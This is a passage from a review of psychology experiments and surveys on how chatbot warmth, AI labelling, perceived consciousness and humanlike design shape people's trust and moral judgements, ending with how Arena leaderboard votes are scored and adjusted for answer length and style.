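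In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) gave each person only one version of a chatbot. In their first study, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked with a chatbot that was "relational" (warm and empathetic), "non-relational" (factual and free of emotional language) or left in its default style. People who had the relational version found it more human-like and more empathetic, and felt closer to it, than people who had either of the others. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that they also thought it more capable of emotion and felt a greater sense of belonging. The default version produced results similar to those of the factual one.

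That seems to conflict with Kadambi and colleagues' finding that warmth mattered at the low end of the scale and hardly at all at the high end. The results would be consistent if the default chatbot in Italy was about as cool as the minimal version in Los Angeles, but the two studies didn't measure warmth on a common scale, so we can't check this. Telari told Dolan that publicly available chatbots have since become more relational, so the default in an older experiment may be colder than the chatbots people use now.

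In a second study with 158 people, Telari and colleagues also varied the depth of the conversation, using questions from an exercise that builds closeness between strangers. Deeper questions led people to disclose more about themselves. People who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The relational style again increased closeness. But feeling close to a chatbot is different from thinking it honest, and a chatbot could produce closeness by validating whatever the user says.

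### Personalisation and moral choices

Two other studies measured the parts of trustworthiness separately. Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, tested whether people trust a chatbot for the same reasons they trust a person. Participants read sample exchanges with Conversea, a chatbot invented for the study, and imagined using it. In the personalised version, Conversea addressed the user by name and referred to earlier conversations.

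*Conversing with chatbots*, an article from the University of Basel (Kern, 2025), reports that participants rated the personalised chatbot as more benevolent and more competent, and were more willing to use it and share personal information with it. Their ratings of its integrity and their overall trust were not significantly higher, though this doesn't rule out a small effect on integrity. Remembering a name and an earlier conversation shows attention to the user, which is a plausible sign of benevolence, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot tells the truth.

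Competence and integrity mattered most to whether people saw the chatbot as reliable, and benevolence mattered less as long as the other two were present. This only partly explains why personalisation failed to raise trust, because personalisation did raise perceived competence. The willingness to share personal information is more worrying, because people may disclose more to a chatbot that knows their name without judging it more trustworthy.

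Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested chatbot warmth in a moral setting in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (described in Dolan, 2026, *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*). In the study, 447 people in China, mostly young, urban and well educated, chatted with a chatbot for twenty turns about stress and how to cope with it. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or competent, meaning formal and focused on the task. Participants then read a moral dilemma in which the harm was either minor or a matter of life and death. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one (utilitarian) or refused to cause harm on principle (deontological).

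Conversational style alone had little effect on perceived moral agency (the belief that a chatbot makes deliberate choices and can be held accountable for them) or perceived moral emotion (the belief that it can feel or express concern for others). The effect of style depended on the stakes. When the stakes were low, people tended to attribute more moral emotion to the warm chatbot and to find it more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the competent chatbot, particularly if it gave the utilitarian answer.

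These interactions are less certain than the finding about style alone. Combining two styles, two levels of severity and two kinds of answer left about 56 people in each of eight groups, which is few for detecting a pattern that depends on all three factors. Dolan reports the direction of the effects but not their size. As with Liew and colleagues' measure of perceived morality, a chatbot could score highly on moral agency and still strike people as bad.

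Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it recommended accepting harm to one person to save more people. Zhang suggests they took this as concern for the lives saved. If so, they could infer what the chatbot cared about from its recommendation, but not from its earlier friendliness when discussing stress.

### Sympathy with an AI label

People who rate an AI usually know it is one, and this changes how they value its sympathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. People who believed this rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Some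 suspected without prompting that AI had helped the supposed human, and they gave lower ratings.

The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that affective empathy from a known chatbot did not increase trust. "I feel your pain" depends on the writer being able to feel, unlike "I understand why that hurt", which could be useful from anyone who has understood correctly. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to truly feel, care or be invested in a relationship, and that these qualities make social support work.

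In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied the label and the real author separately, so they could compare AI and human replies apart from the effect of the label. People wrote about a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a human or an AI, labelled as either. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood than human replies did, but the AI label had the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so people who got correctly labelled replies felt about equally heard by humans and AI.

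In other studies, people rated AI replies above human ones even when they knew which were which. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human replies, including those from trained crisis responders, regardless of how they were labelled. The observers were judging messages to someone else, which may make it easier to admire the writing without asking whether the writer cares.

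Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to receive sympathy from a human or an AI, and labelled the source truthfully. In the first three studies, people imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to find that their father had died in his sleep, and picked a human or an AI reply each time.

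| Study | Participants | Human reply chosen | AI's lead in rated empathy or quality (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |

In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The third used replies written by crisis responders or chosen for their quality by earlier researchers, and the AI's lead over them nearly disappeared. Much of the AI's lead was therefore due to the ordinary quality of the human replies. People also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, so those who disliked the idea of AI sympathy contributed fewer ratings of it.

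Participants in these studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. In the second study, replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic, and this relation was stronger for human replies than AI ones. A person's effort is a reasonable sign of caring because they could have spent the time on something else. A model can produce a long, attentive paragraph with almost no effort, and participants seem to have only partly accounted for this.

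The AI label affects perceived reliability as well as sympathy. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* tested three labels on medical advice: human, AI, and human and AI together. About 350 people saw each label. In the first study, people rated advice labelled as human more empathic (Cohen's d = 0.27, a small effect) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labelled as AI. They rated advice labelled as joint work no better than advice labelled as AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so it didn't lower every rating.

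Label effects also occur in conversations. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when people believed they were talking to a human.

In all these studies, raters who give a message a lower rating when it is labelled as AI-written may be prejudiced or may be making a reasonable inference. A caring message from a person is some evidence that the person will help later, and the same message from a model may be weaker evidence. When raters know they are comparing several AIs, the label applies to all of them, so lowering every rating by the same amount would not change the ranking. But Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction is not uniform, and that ratings will fall more for a model that claims to share people's feelings than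 for one that shows it has understood those feelings.

### Pessimistic and restrained chatbots

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test of a negative tone. In the study, 360 people in the EU and UK talked for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive stance, and rational or emotional reasoning. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give and filled in a questionnaire that measured general trust, competence, benevolence and perceived risk separately.

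| Change in the chatbot | General trust | Competence | Benevolence | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic instead of optimistic | −0.22 | −0.37 | No effect | Depended on reasoning style |
| Rational instead of emotional | No effect | +0.36 | No effect | −0.41 |
| Submissive instead of authoritative | No effect | No effect | +0.21 (borderline) | No effect |

Pessimism made the chatbot seem less competent and less trustworthy, but no less well-meaning. All the effects were small. Together, the three features explained under 2% of the variation in trust and about 6% in competence. Rational reasoning lowered perceived risk overall, but not for every chatbot. Perceived risk was lowest when the chatbot was rational and optimistic, and highest when it was rational and pessimistic.

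Some of the null results may be due to weak manipulations. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified the chatbot's attitude, but only 74% identified its reasoning style and 59% its stance. Fewer than half the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational. The finding that reasoning style did not affect trust is therefore less certain than the finding about attitude.

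Pessimistic chatbots also collected more money, although the difference was tiny and of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). People who trusted the chatbot more gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. If pessimism did increase donations, it may have done so despite lowering trust, perhaps by making the animals' situation seem more urgent. People who talked to pessimistic chatbots reported feeling markedly worse.

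The pessimistic chatbot had instructions never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, while the optimistic one had instructions to share success stories. Every version also had instructions to make up realistic data and stories, so participants heard different claims as well as different tones. Lower trust in the pessimistic version could be a reaction to its tone, its claims or the low mood it caused. The cause matters because raters who mark down gloomy answers in general may mark down honest ones. If the friend's café is likely to fail, for example, a gloomy answer is more honest than a cheerful one.

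Experiments have tested emotional restraint more than negative emotion. The non-relational chatbot in Italy, the formal one in China and the minimal-warmth versions in Los Angeles were all emotionally restrained. Restraint made chatbots seem less human and less close, and the most extreme restraint lowered trust a little. But in China it appeared to help when lives were at stake. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that sounded irritated, hurt or angry with the user. They also didn't test one that declined to express a feeling because it was unsure it had one, which people might take as coldness or as honesty.

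### Why the results differ

The studies disagree about how much warmth matters partly because participants had different things at stake. Warmth mattered about three times as much as competence in the trust game, but only about a quarter as much in Kadambi and colleagues' chats. In the trust game, the other player could keep the participant's money, so the outcome depended on its motives, and competence might only make it better at keeping the money. In a chat about biology or a healthy lifestyle, a warm chatbot is still useless if it doesn't know the subject.

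| Study | What varied | Contact with the AI | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samson and Zaleskiewicz | A stated motive | None before sending money | Money sent |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Displayed warmth and empathy | Two exchanges per version | Trust, usefulness, human-likeness |
| Telari and colleagues | Displayed warmth | Eight minutes in the first study | Closeness, empathy, human-likeness |
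| Lalot and Bertram | Personalisation | Read examples and imagined using it | Benevolence, competence, integrity, trust |
| Zhang and Zhao | Displayed warmth or formality | Twenty turns, then a moral dilemma | Moral agency, moral emotion, trustworthiness |
| Genç and colleagues | Attitude, stance and reasoning style | Three minutes | Trust, competence, benevolence, risk, donations |

A stated motive and a displayed tone also give people different evidence. In the trust game, the experimenters told participants what the player wanted, and participants had little reason to doubt them. A chatbot can sound friendly without meaning well, so we would expect a stated motive to have the larger effect even if people reasoned perfectly. To compare the two directly, an experiment would have to vary motive and tone independently, for instance by giving a curt tone to a chatbot said to serve the user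 and a kind tone to one said to serve its owner.

Warmth did not consistently matter more in longer conversations. Two exchanges were enough for it to affect trust in Los Angeles, while twenty turns of warmth in China had little overall effect on moral impressions. This may be because Zhang and Zhao's participants saw the chatbot take a position on a moral dilemma just before they rated it, which told them more about its values than its earlier tone did. When people see only a single reply or a short chat about nothing in particular, they have little besides tone to judge. A longer conversation can therefore strengthen the influence of warmth by giving the chatbot more chances to be supportive, or weaken it by giving people better evidence of the chatbot's character.

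For judgements of character, the choice of which outcome to measure matters most. Warmth resembles benevolence, so people may reasonably take one as a sign of the other, although whether a warm model serves its users well, or even answers them as accurately, is a separate question. Warmth has no such link with integrity, since a financial adviser who asks after a client's children may still hide the fees. Lalot and Bertram give the clearest separate result on integrity. They found that a feature that made the chatbot seem more benevolent did not significantly increase its perceived integrity. A general trust score would not show that difference, nor would a public vote in which people choose the answer they prefer. In Genç and colleagues' study, by contrast, people trusted the pessimistic chatbot less, but its perceived benevolence stayed the same. Even a change that is purely emotional in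 intent may therefore alter how able an AI seems without affecting judgements of its goodwill.

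## Surveys and experiments on perceived aliveness

Kadambi and colleagues varied affective empathy in a chatbot and found that it can seem more human without being trusted more. But readers might still judge a model differently once it seems alive or conscious. To find out, researchers have to establish which features of a text give that impression, and whether people who form it then trust the model more or credit it with moral understanding.

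Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, separate these questions about readers from the question of whether any model has experiences. The features that persuade people a system is conscious are not necessarily the ones that would make it conscious. Researchers also have no agreed measure of AI consciousness to compare people's impressions with, so in terms of the lens model, they can study how readers use cues to consciousness but not how valid those cues are.

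### What makes text seem conscious

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, asked 123 South Korean adults how conscious an AI seemed in each of 99 passages. The passages came from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Participants knew that an AI had written the passages, and first read a short explanation of subjective consciousness. Three researchers independently scored every passage from 1 to 5 on eight features and used the middle score for each feature.

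| Feature | What a high score meant |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The AI treats itself as a distinct entity and reflects on its internal states |
| Emotionality | It expresses feelings of its own |
| Empathy | It recognises and responds to other people's feelings |
| Knowledge | It draws on extensive information |
| Logical reasoning | It supports its ideas with arguments |
| Fluency | It uses sophisticated, fitting language, including metaphor and humour |
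| Unexpectedness | It connects ideas in novel ways |
| Subjective expressiveness | It gives views of its own, beyond facts or simple agreement |

Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate linear regression for each participant, using that person's 99 ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ · self-reflection + b₂ · emotionality + … + b₈ · subjective expressiveness + error

The coefficient b₁ estimates how much a person's rating goes up when a passage scores one point higher on self-reflection and the same on every other feature. A single regression on everyone's average ratings would have hidden disagreements, because a feature that raises some people's ratings and lowers other people's can average out to zero.

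The eight features predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 people. The other 41 may have responded to features that nobody scored, or rated inconsistently. Self-reflection had a reliable effect on 39 people, mostly raising perceived consciousness, and emotionality had a similar effect on 35. Knowledge also had a reliable effect on 39 people, but mostly lowered perceived consciousness. Even the most influential features therefore had a detectable effect on fewer than a third of participants.

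Empathy had no clear effect overall. In the café example, the sympathetic opening, "That sounds like a hard position to be in", would count as empathy, and the remark about feeling uneasy as emotionality. These results suggest that the remark would make the model seem more conscious to some readers, but the opening would make little difference.

The passages were excerpts from natural conversations, so their features varied with the topic. In a passage that scored high for self-reflection, the AI was probably discussing itself, and participants may have responded to that topic or to an outright claim of having an inner life. The scoring may also be unreliable. According to the paper, the researchers settled disagreements by consensus when their scores differed by more than 4 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5, though this may be a misprint.

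To look for types of reader, Kang and colleagues turned each coefficient into a score by multiplying it by −ln(p), where p is its adjusted p-value. This gives the most weight to effects that are both large and reliable. For example, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 2.3 if p is 0.01, but only 0.35 if p is 0.5. They then grouped people with similar patterns across the eight scores, and settled on seven groups.

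| Group | What most distinguished its members' ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fluency lowered perceived consciousness |
| 2 | Knowledge lowered it and fluency raised it |
| 3 | Knowledge lowered it strongly, and little else mattered |
| 4 | Unexpectedness raised it |
| 5 | Self-reflection raised it |
| 6 | Subjective expressiveness raised it |
| 7 | Emotionality raised it |

Sophisticated language made the AI seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. Some people may take an elegant metaphor as a sign of a mind, and others as a sign of a machine trained on elegant prose. When Kang and Kim removed each person in turn and reassigned them to the group they most resembled, 79 of the 82 returned to their original group. The groups are therefore distinct within this sample, but people elsewhere might divide differently.

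Kang and Kim also had nine language models rate the same passages and analysed 30 sets of ratings from each. Of the 270 sets, 268 most resembled the ratings of group 5, whose members responded to self-reflection. Only 13% of randomly generated patterns did so. A developer who asks a model how conscious a response will seem to people may therefore learn only how it would seem to one type of reader.

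People may not think much about a chatbot's consciousness until a survey brings it up. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. On a five-point scale, 75% then rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked people in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample by hand often disagreed (mean Cohen's kappa of 0.28).

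The way researchers ask also seems to affect how many people call an AI conscious. Colombatto and colleagues used a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. About 43% of their American participants chose 1, and the median was 6. Wording is not the only difference, since these participants all lived in one country and rated ChatGPT in general, not right after talking to it. But wording may still matter, because some people may take "conscious" in a list of adjectives to mean little more than alert.

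Perceived human-likeness also varied by country. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 on average, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29.

### Attributed consciousness and trust

In the experiment with population questions, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but did not follow its advice more often. The advice Colombatto and colleagues showed each participant actually came from someone who had done the task earlier, not from ChatGPT. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers. It contradicted the participant on 39% of questions, and participants then switched their answers 58% of the time.

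Participants saw only which country "ChatGPT" had chosen, with no explanation or conversation, so differences in how often they took the advice can't be due to tone or wording. The study measured how people's existing beliefs about ChatGPT relate to their use of it, not how they react to a text that seems alive.

Colombatto and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well pairs of hypotheses predicted their data. The data were about 50 times more likely if attributed consciousness and advice-taking were unrelated than if they were positively correlated. They favoured no correlation over a correlation in either direction by only about two to one, which is inconclusive. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious were less inclined to take its advice.

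The way participants were recruited is another reason not to rely on the small negative correlation. The researchers planned for 200 participants, found the result inconclusive, and kept recruiting until they reached a new limit of 500, of whom 410 passed their checks. Adding participants after looking at the data makes an ordinary p-value, such as this correlation's 0.043, less trustworthy.

The overall result may also mask two opposing tendencies. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to rate it as more capable of feelings and, to a lesser extent, as more intelligent. People tended to take more of its advice when they rated it as more intelligent, but less when they rated it as more capable of feelings. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts. They add that a capacity for emotions may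 matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

The positive correlation between attributed consciousness and general trust is well supported statistically but modest (r = 0.25). Attributed consciousness accounts for about 6% of the variation in stated trust. Enthusiasm for AI could produce this correlation, since an enthusiast may rate ChatGPT highly on any question. Advice-taking is less open to this problem because it is measured by what people did rather than the ratings they gave.

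In Kang and colleagues' survey, people who knew more about language models thought it more likely that Claude 3 Opus was conscious (ρ = 0.34), as did people who used chatbots more often (ρ = 0.31). Colombatto and colleagues found no such relation with the use of chatbots like ChatGPT once they accounted for the use of other kinds of AI. However, more frequent users of social AI, such as the companion chatbot app Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less. Kang and colleagues did not ask about companion apps separately, so users of these apps may explain part of the Korean result.

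*Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular Replika users and 135 non-users. In both groups, people who saw chatbots like Replika as more conscious and humanlike had more positive opinions of them, contrary to the common assumption that people find such AI disturbing. This may be because people come to see a mind in a chatbot they already like.

### Animacy and perceived morality

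Population questions have no moral content, but Liew and colleagues came closer to judgements of character by having 758 respondents consider moral dilemmas on subjects such as consent, abortion and conflicts between religious beliefs and personal choices. They measured aliveness with the animacy scale from the Godspeed questionnaire, which was originally designed to record impressions of robots. A high score means that an AI seems lively and responsive instead of mechanical. They also used the questionnaire's separate scales for anthropomorphism, likeability and intelligence.

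In the usual Godspeed questionnaire, people place a machine between two opposites, such as "seemed like a machine" and "seemed like a human". Liew and colleagues reworded the items as statements about AI chatbots and asked respondents how far they agreed. They also measured perceived agency, the extent to which people see an AI as acting on its own intentions and not just following its programming or its makers' wishes. This is narrower than the agency dimension Gray, Gray and Wegner described, since a system could plan well while only following instructions.

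Liew and colleagues then estimated how each impression related to perceived agency and perceived morality. The numbers below are standardised, so a value of 0.33 means that, with the other impressions held constant, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure tended to score a third of a standard deviation higher on the second.

| Impression of the AI | Link to perceived agency | Direct link to perceived morality |
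|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.33 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.15 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Likeability | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.20 |

People who found chatbots lively tended to see them as acting on their own intentions, and people who saw them that way tended to think they could tell right from wrong. The link from animacy to perceived agency was 0.33 and the link from perceived agency to perceived morality was 0.28, which gives an indirect link of about 0.09 (0.33 × 0.28). Likeability and intelligence were linked directly to perceived morality, so someone could think a chatbot morally capable because it is pleasant or clever, without thinking it has a will of its own.

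These links are all small, and together the measures explained 31% of the variation in perceived morality. Greater perceived agency might also lead people to judge a badly behaved model more harshly, though Liew and colleagues did not test this in their survey. They note that people hold an entity more responsible when they see it as acting independently, so a reader may judge flattery more harshly if they see it as deliberate rather than as a flaw in a program.

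Liew and colleagues suggest that the link between likeability and perceived morality may be a halo effect. They cite experiments in which people judged the same moral decision less favourably when a creepy or unlikeable robot made it than when a more likeable one did. Those experiments hold conduct constant, which a survey of general impressions can't do. But they varied a robot's appearance, and we can't assume that lively prose affects judgements in the same way.

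Respondents had to imagine a chatbot's advice, which is a weak substitute for getting it. They read the dilemmas and some example questions a user might ask, but no chatbot's reply. Their answers therefore reflect what they already thought of systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. About three-quarters used chatbots at least a few times a week, so those beliefs had some basis in experience, but the survey can't show that livelier text makes a model seem more moral. The convenience sample was also narrow, since two-thirds of respondents were 18 to 20 years old and most were ethnic Chinese Malaysians.

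Measuring everything in one questionnaire is also a problem because people who tend to agree with statements, or who like AI, will score higher on every scale, and this alone produces correlations between the scales. Liew and colleagues ran two standard checks for this bias. In one, a single common factor accounted for 27% of the variation across all the questions, well below the usual limit of 50%. That rules out a bias that dominates the answers, but a much weaker one could still produce correlations of around 0.2.

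The survey also can't establish whether people perceive aliveness or agency first. Liew and colleagues assume that seeming alive leads people to see agency, but people who already believe that chatbots have their own intentions may describe them as lively for that reason, which would produce the same correlations.

Respondents barely distinguished seeming alive from seeming human. The estimated correlation between the animacy and anthropomorphism scales, corrected for measurement error, was 0.89, just under the conventional limit of 0.90 for treating two scales as distinct. The difference between their links to agency, 0.33 and 0.15, may therefore mean little. The researchers also dropped two statements from the anthropomorphism scale because they fitted poorly with the others. One of them was that chatbots communicate "smoothly and elegantly". The researchers suggest that students who use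 chatbots for coursework may expect them to communicate smoothly and no longer see this as human.

### Experiments that make a chatbot more humanlike

Experiments can avoid the problem of causal order by changing the chatbot and seeing whether trust changes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in their second study, with 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers separately turned two sets of the chatbot's humanlike features on or off. The design features were a human name and emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociability features were warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

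Humanlike design raised ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, sociability raised them by 0.18, and both together raised them by 0.39, compared with a version that had neither. The combination raised seven of the ten ratings but had no significant effect on how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed.

Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, under much the same rules as in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment, and chose how many of their 100 points, worth real money, to send. They sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (Cohen's d = 0.002). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, ruled out differences of 0.2 standard deviations or more. People's stated trust did not rise overall either, though they sent more messages to the most humanlike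 version (d = 0.25).

This is the best evidence here on how human-likeness affects trust, because the sample was large and people had real conversations in their own languages. However, an upload error kept the researchers from registering their analysis plan before they collected data, though they had written it in advance. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth was at Google Research during the study. The conversations were short and about everyday matters, so the result may not apply to someone seeking advice in a crisis.

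In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a building on fire. The chatbot used either humanlike or machine-like language. Participants also received either no information about its reliability, a statement that it was about 75% reliable, or that statement plus colours marking which details were more certain. They then completed an 11-item trust questionnaire with a seven-point scale. One item was about whether the chatbot would do its best to help, so the score partly reflects perceived benevolence.

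Humanlike language had no significant effect on trust, which averaged about 4.84 for the humanlike chatbot and 4.81 for the machine-like one. But in an unplanned analysis, people who rated the chatbot as livelier on the Godspeed scale trusted it slightly more (β = 0.10). Perceived intelligence was much more strongly related to trust (β = 0.56).

The manipulation was weak. Humanlike language raised ratings of human-likeness by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and participants watched someone else's conversation instead of having their own. The machine-like version was also shorter, which may be why participants remembered slightly more from it.

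### Why surveys and experiments disagree

The correlations are so small that the null results do little to contradict them. In the TNO study, humanlike language raised perceived liveliness by about 0.18 points. If the link between liveliness and trust were entirely causal, that increase would raise trust by about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale. The observed difference in trust was 0.03, and both figures are too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment with 606 people.

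A similar calculation for the trust game predicts only a small effect. The most humanlike version of the chatbot raised ratings of human-likeness by about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of ratings in the first study. If seeing a chatbot as human affects the amount people send as strongly as attributed consciousness correlated with general trust in the American study, the amount sent would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations, well within the range that the equivalence test treated as negligible. The experiment does rule out large effects of this kind of design on people in general, the effects that would matter most to anyone worried that human-likeness misleads people.

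The experiments also did not test the cues that most increased perceived consciousness in Korea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave the chatbot instructions meant to prevent deception, which in their first study stopped it from saying that it had a body or emotions. In their second study, adding empathy and warmth did not make the chatbot seem more conscious. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that expressed emotion affected perceived consciousness but empathy had no clear effect. Neither experiment shows how people's trust changes when a model claims to have feelings or reflects on its own inner states.

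The trust game may also have left little room for style to matter. The researchers told all participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that people send much less to an AI that they believe is self-interested, and a friendly name and a few emojis may do little to offset this. But this can't explain why stated trust also did not rise. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike versions seemed no more competent and no better aligned with people's goals. The strong link between trust and perceived intelligence in the TNO study is consistent with this.

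Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these affected how well it drove. A voice may make a car seem more capable, whereas a chatbot already converses fluently without a name. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that making an agent humanlike raises people's stated trust more than their trusting behaviour, and they found the same difference with ChatGPT.

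The overall average also combines opposite reactions from different countries. In Brazil, humanlike features raised stated trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but without the added sociability lowered both. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country, so they are far less certain than the overall result. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may have found the design performative or manipulative.

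## What votes and ratings of real conversations show

Most of the experiments so far had a few hundred participants, who read answers from chatbots or talked to chatbots that researchers had set up. Far more people judge chatbots on their own questions. Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena, they had cast more than five million votes by February 2026. Developers collect similar ratings from their own users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer.

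Nobody asks these voters whether a model is honest or kind. Their votes show which features of manner go along with being liked.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single number, β, for its strength. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

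The difference β_A − β_B equals the log-odds of a win for A, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) when A's expected share of the votes is p. Two equally strong models have log-odds of 0, so each has an expected share of half the votes.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that this statistical model can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired in a vote, as long as they have opponents in common. Arena then converts the strengths to the same points scale as the Elo ratings that Wu and Aji used.

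A single strength score is a simplification because it combines results from different kinds of prompt. A model that writes good poems but bad code scores somewhere in between, unless the analyst fits a separate score for each kind of prompt, as Arena does for some categories.

### Adding style to the equation

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of a model's score came from its style. Their method, which LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published in August of that year, adds the differences in style between the two answers to the same regression:

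log-odds(A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is a coefficient that the regression estimates from the votes along with the strengths. The first version had four features: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

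The same method works for tone. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, so the log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. A's replies are one unit more positive in tone than B's, and the regression coefficient for tone is 0.5. Adjusting for tone reduces the log-odds to 0.405 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.095, which gives A an expected share of about 48%. On Arena's scale, A goes from 70 points ahead of B to 16 points behind. The adjusted figure is a prediction of how people would vote if the two models wrote in the same tone, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the coefficient.

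The coefficient of 0.5 has to be estimated from other votes. The regression can separate the effect of a model's tone from the effect of its answers because tone varies from one reply to the next, both for the model and for its opponents. If A's replies were always exactly one unit more positive than B's and nobody had voted on any other models, it would be impossible to work out whether people liked A's tone or its answers.

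When Li and colleagues first adjusted for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time.

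People still reward long, formatted answers from recent models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then collected votes on the chatbots online and at a conference. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. NVIDIA's chatbot, built from the same base model, led the agents' best chatbot by 21 points in the ordinary ratings, but by only one point after adjustment for style. The coefficients for individual style features are uncertain because the ratings rest on only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. Length had a smaller coefficient than lists and bold text in the first round but the largest in the second.

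### Tone in Arena's votes

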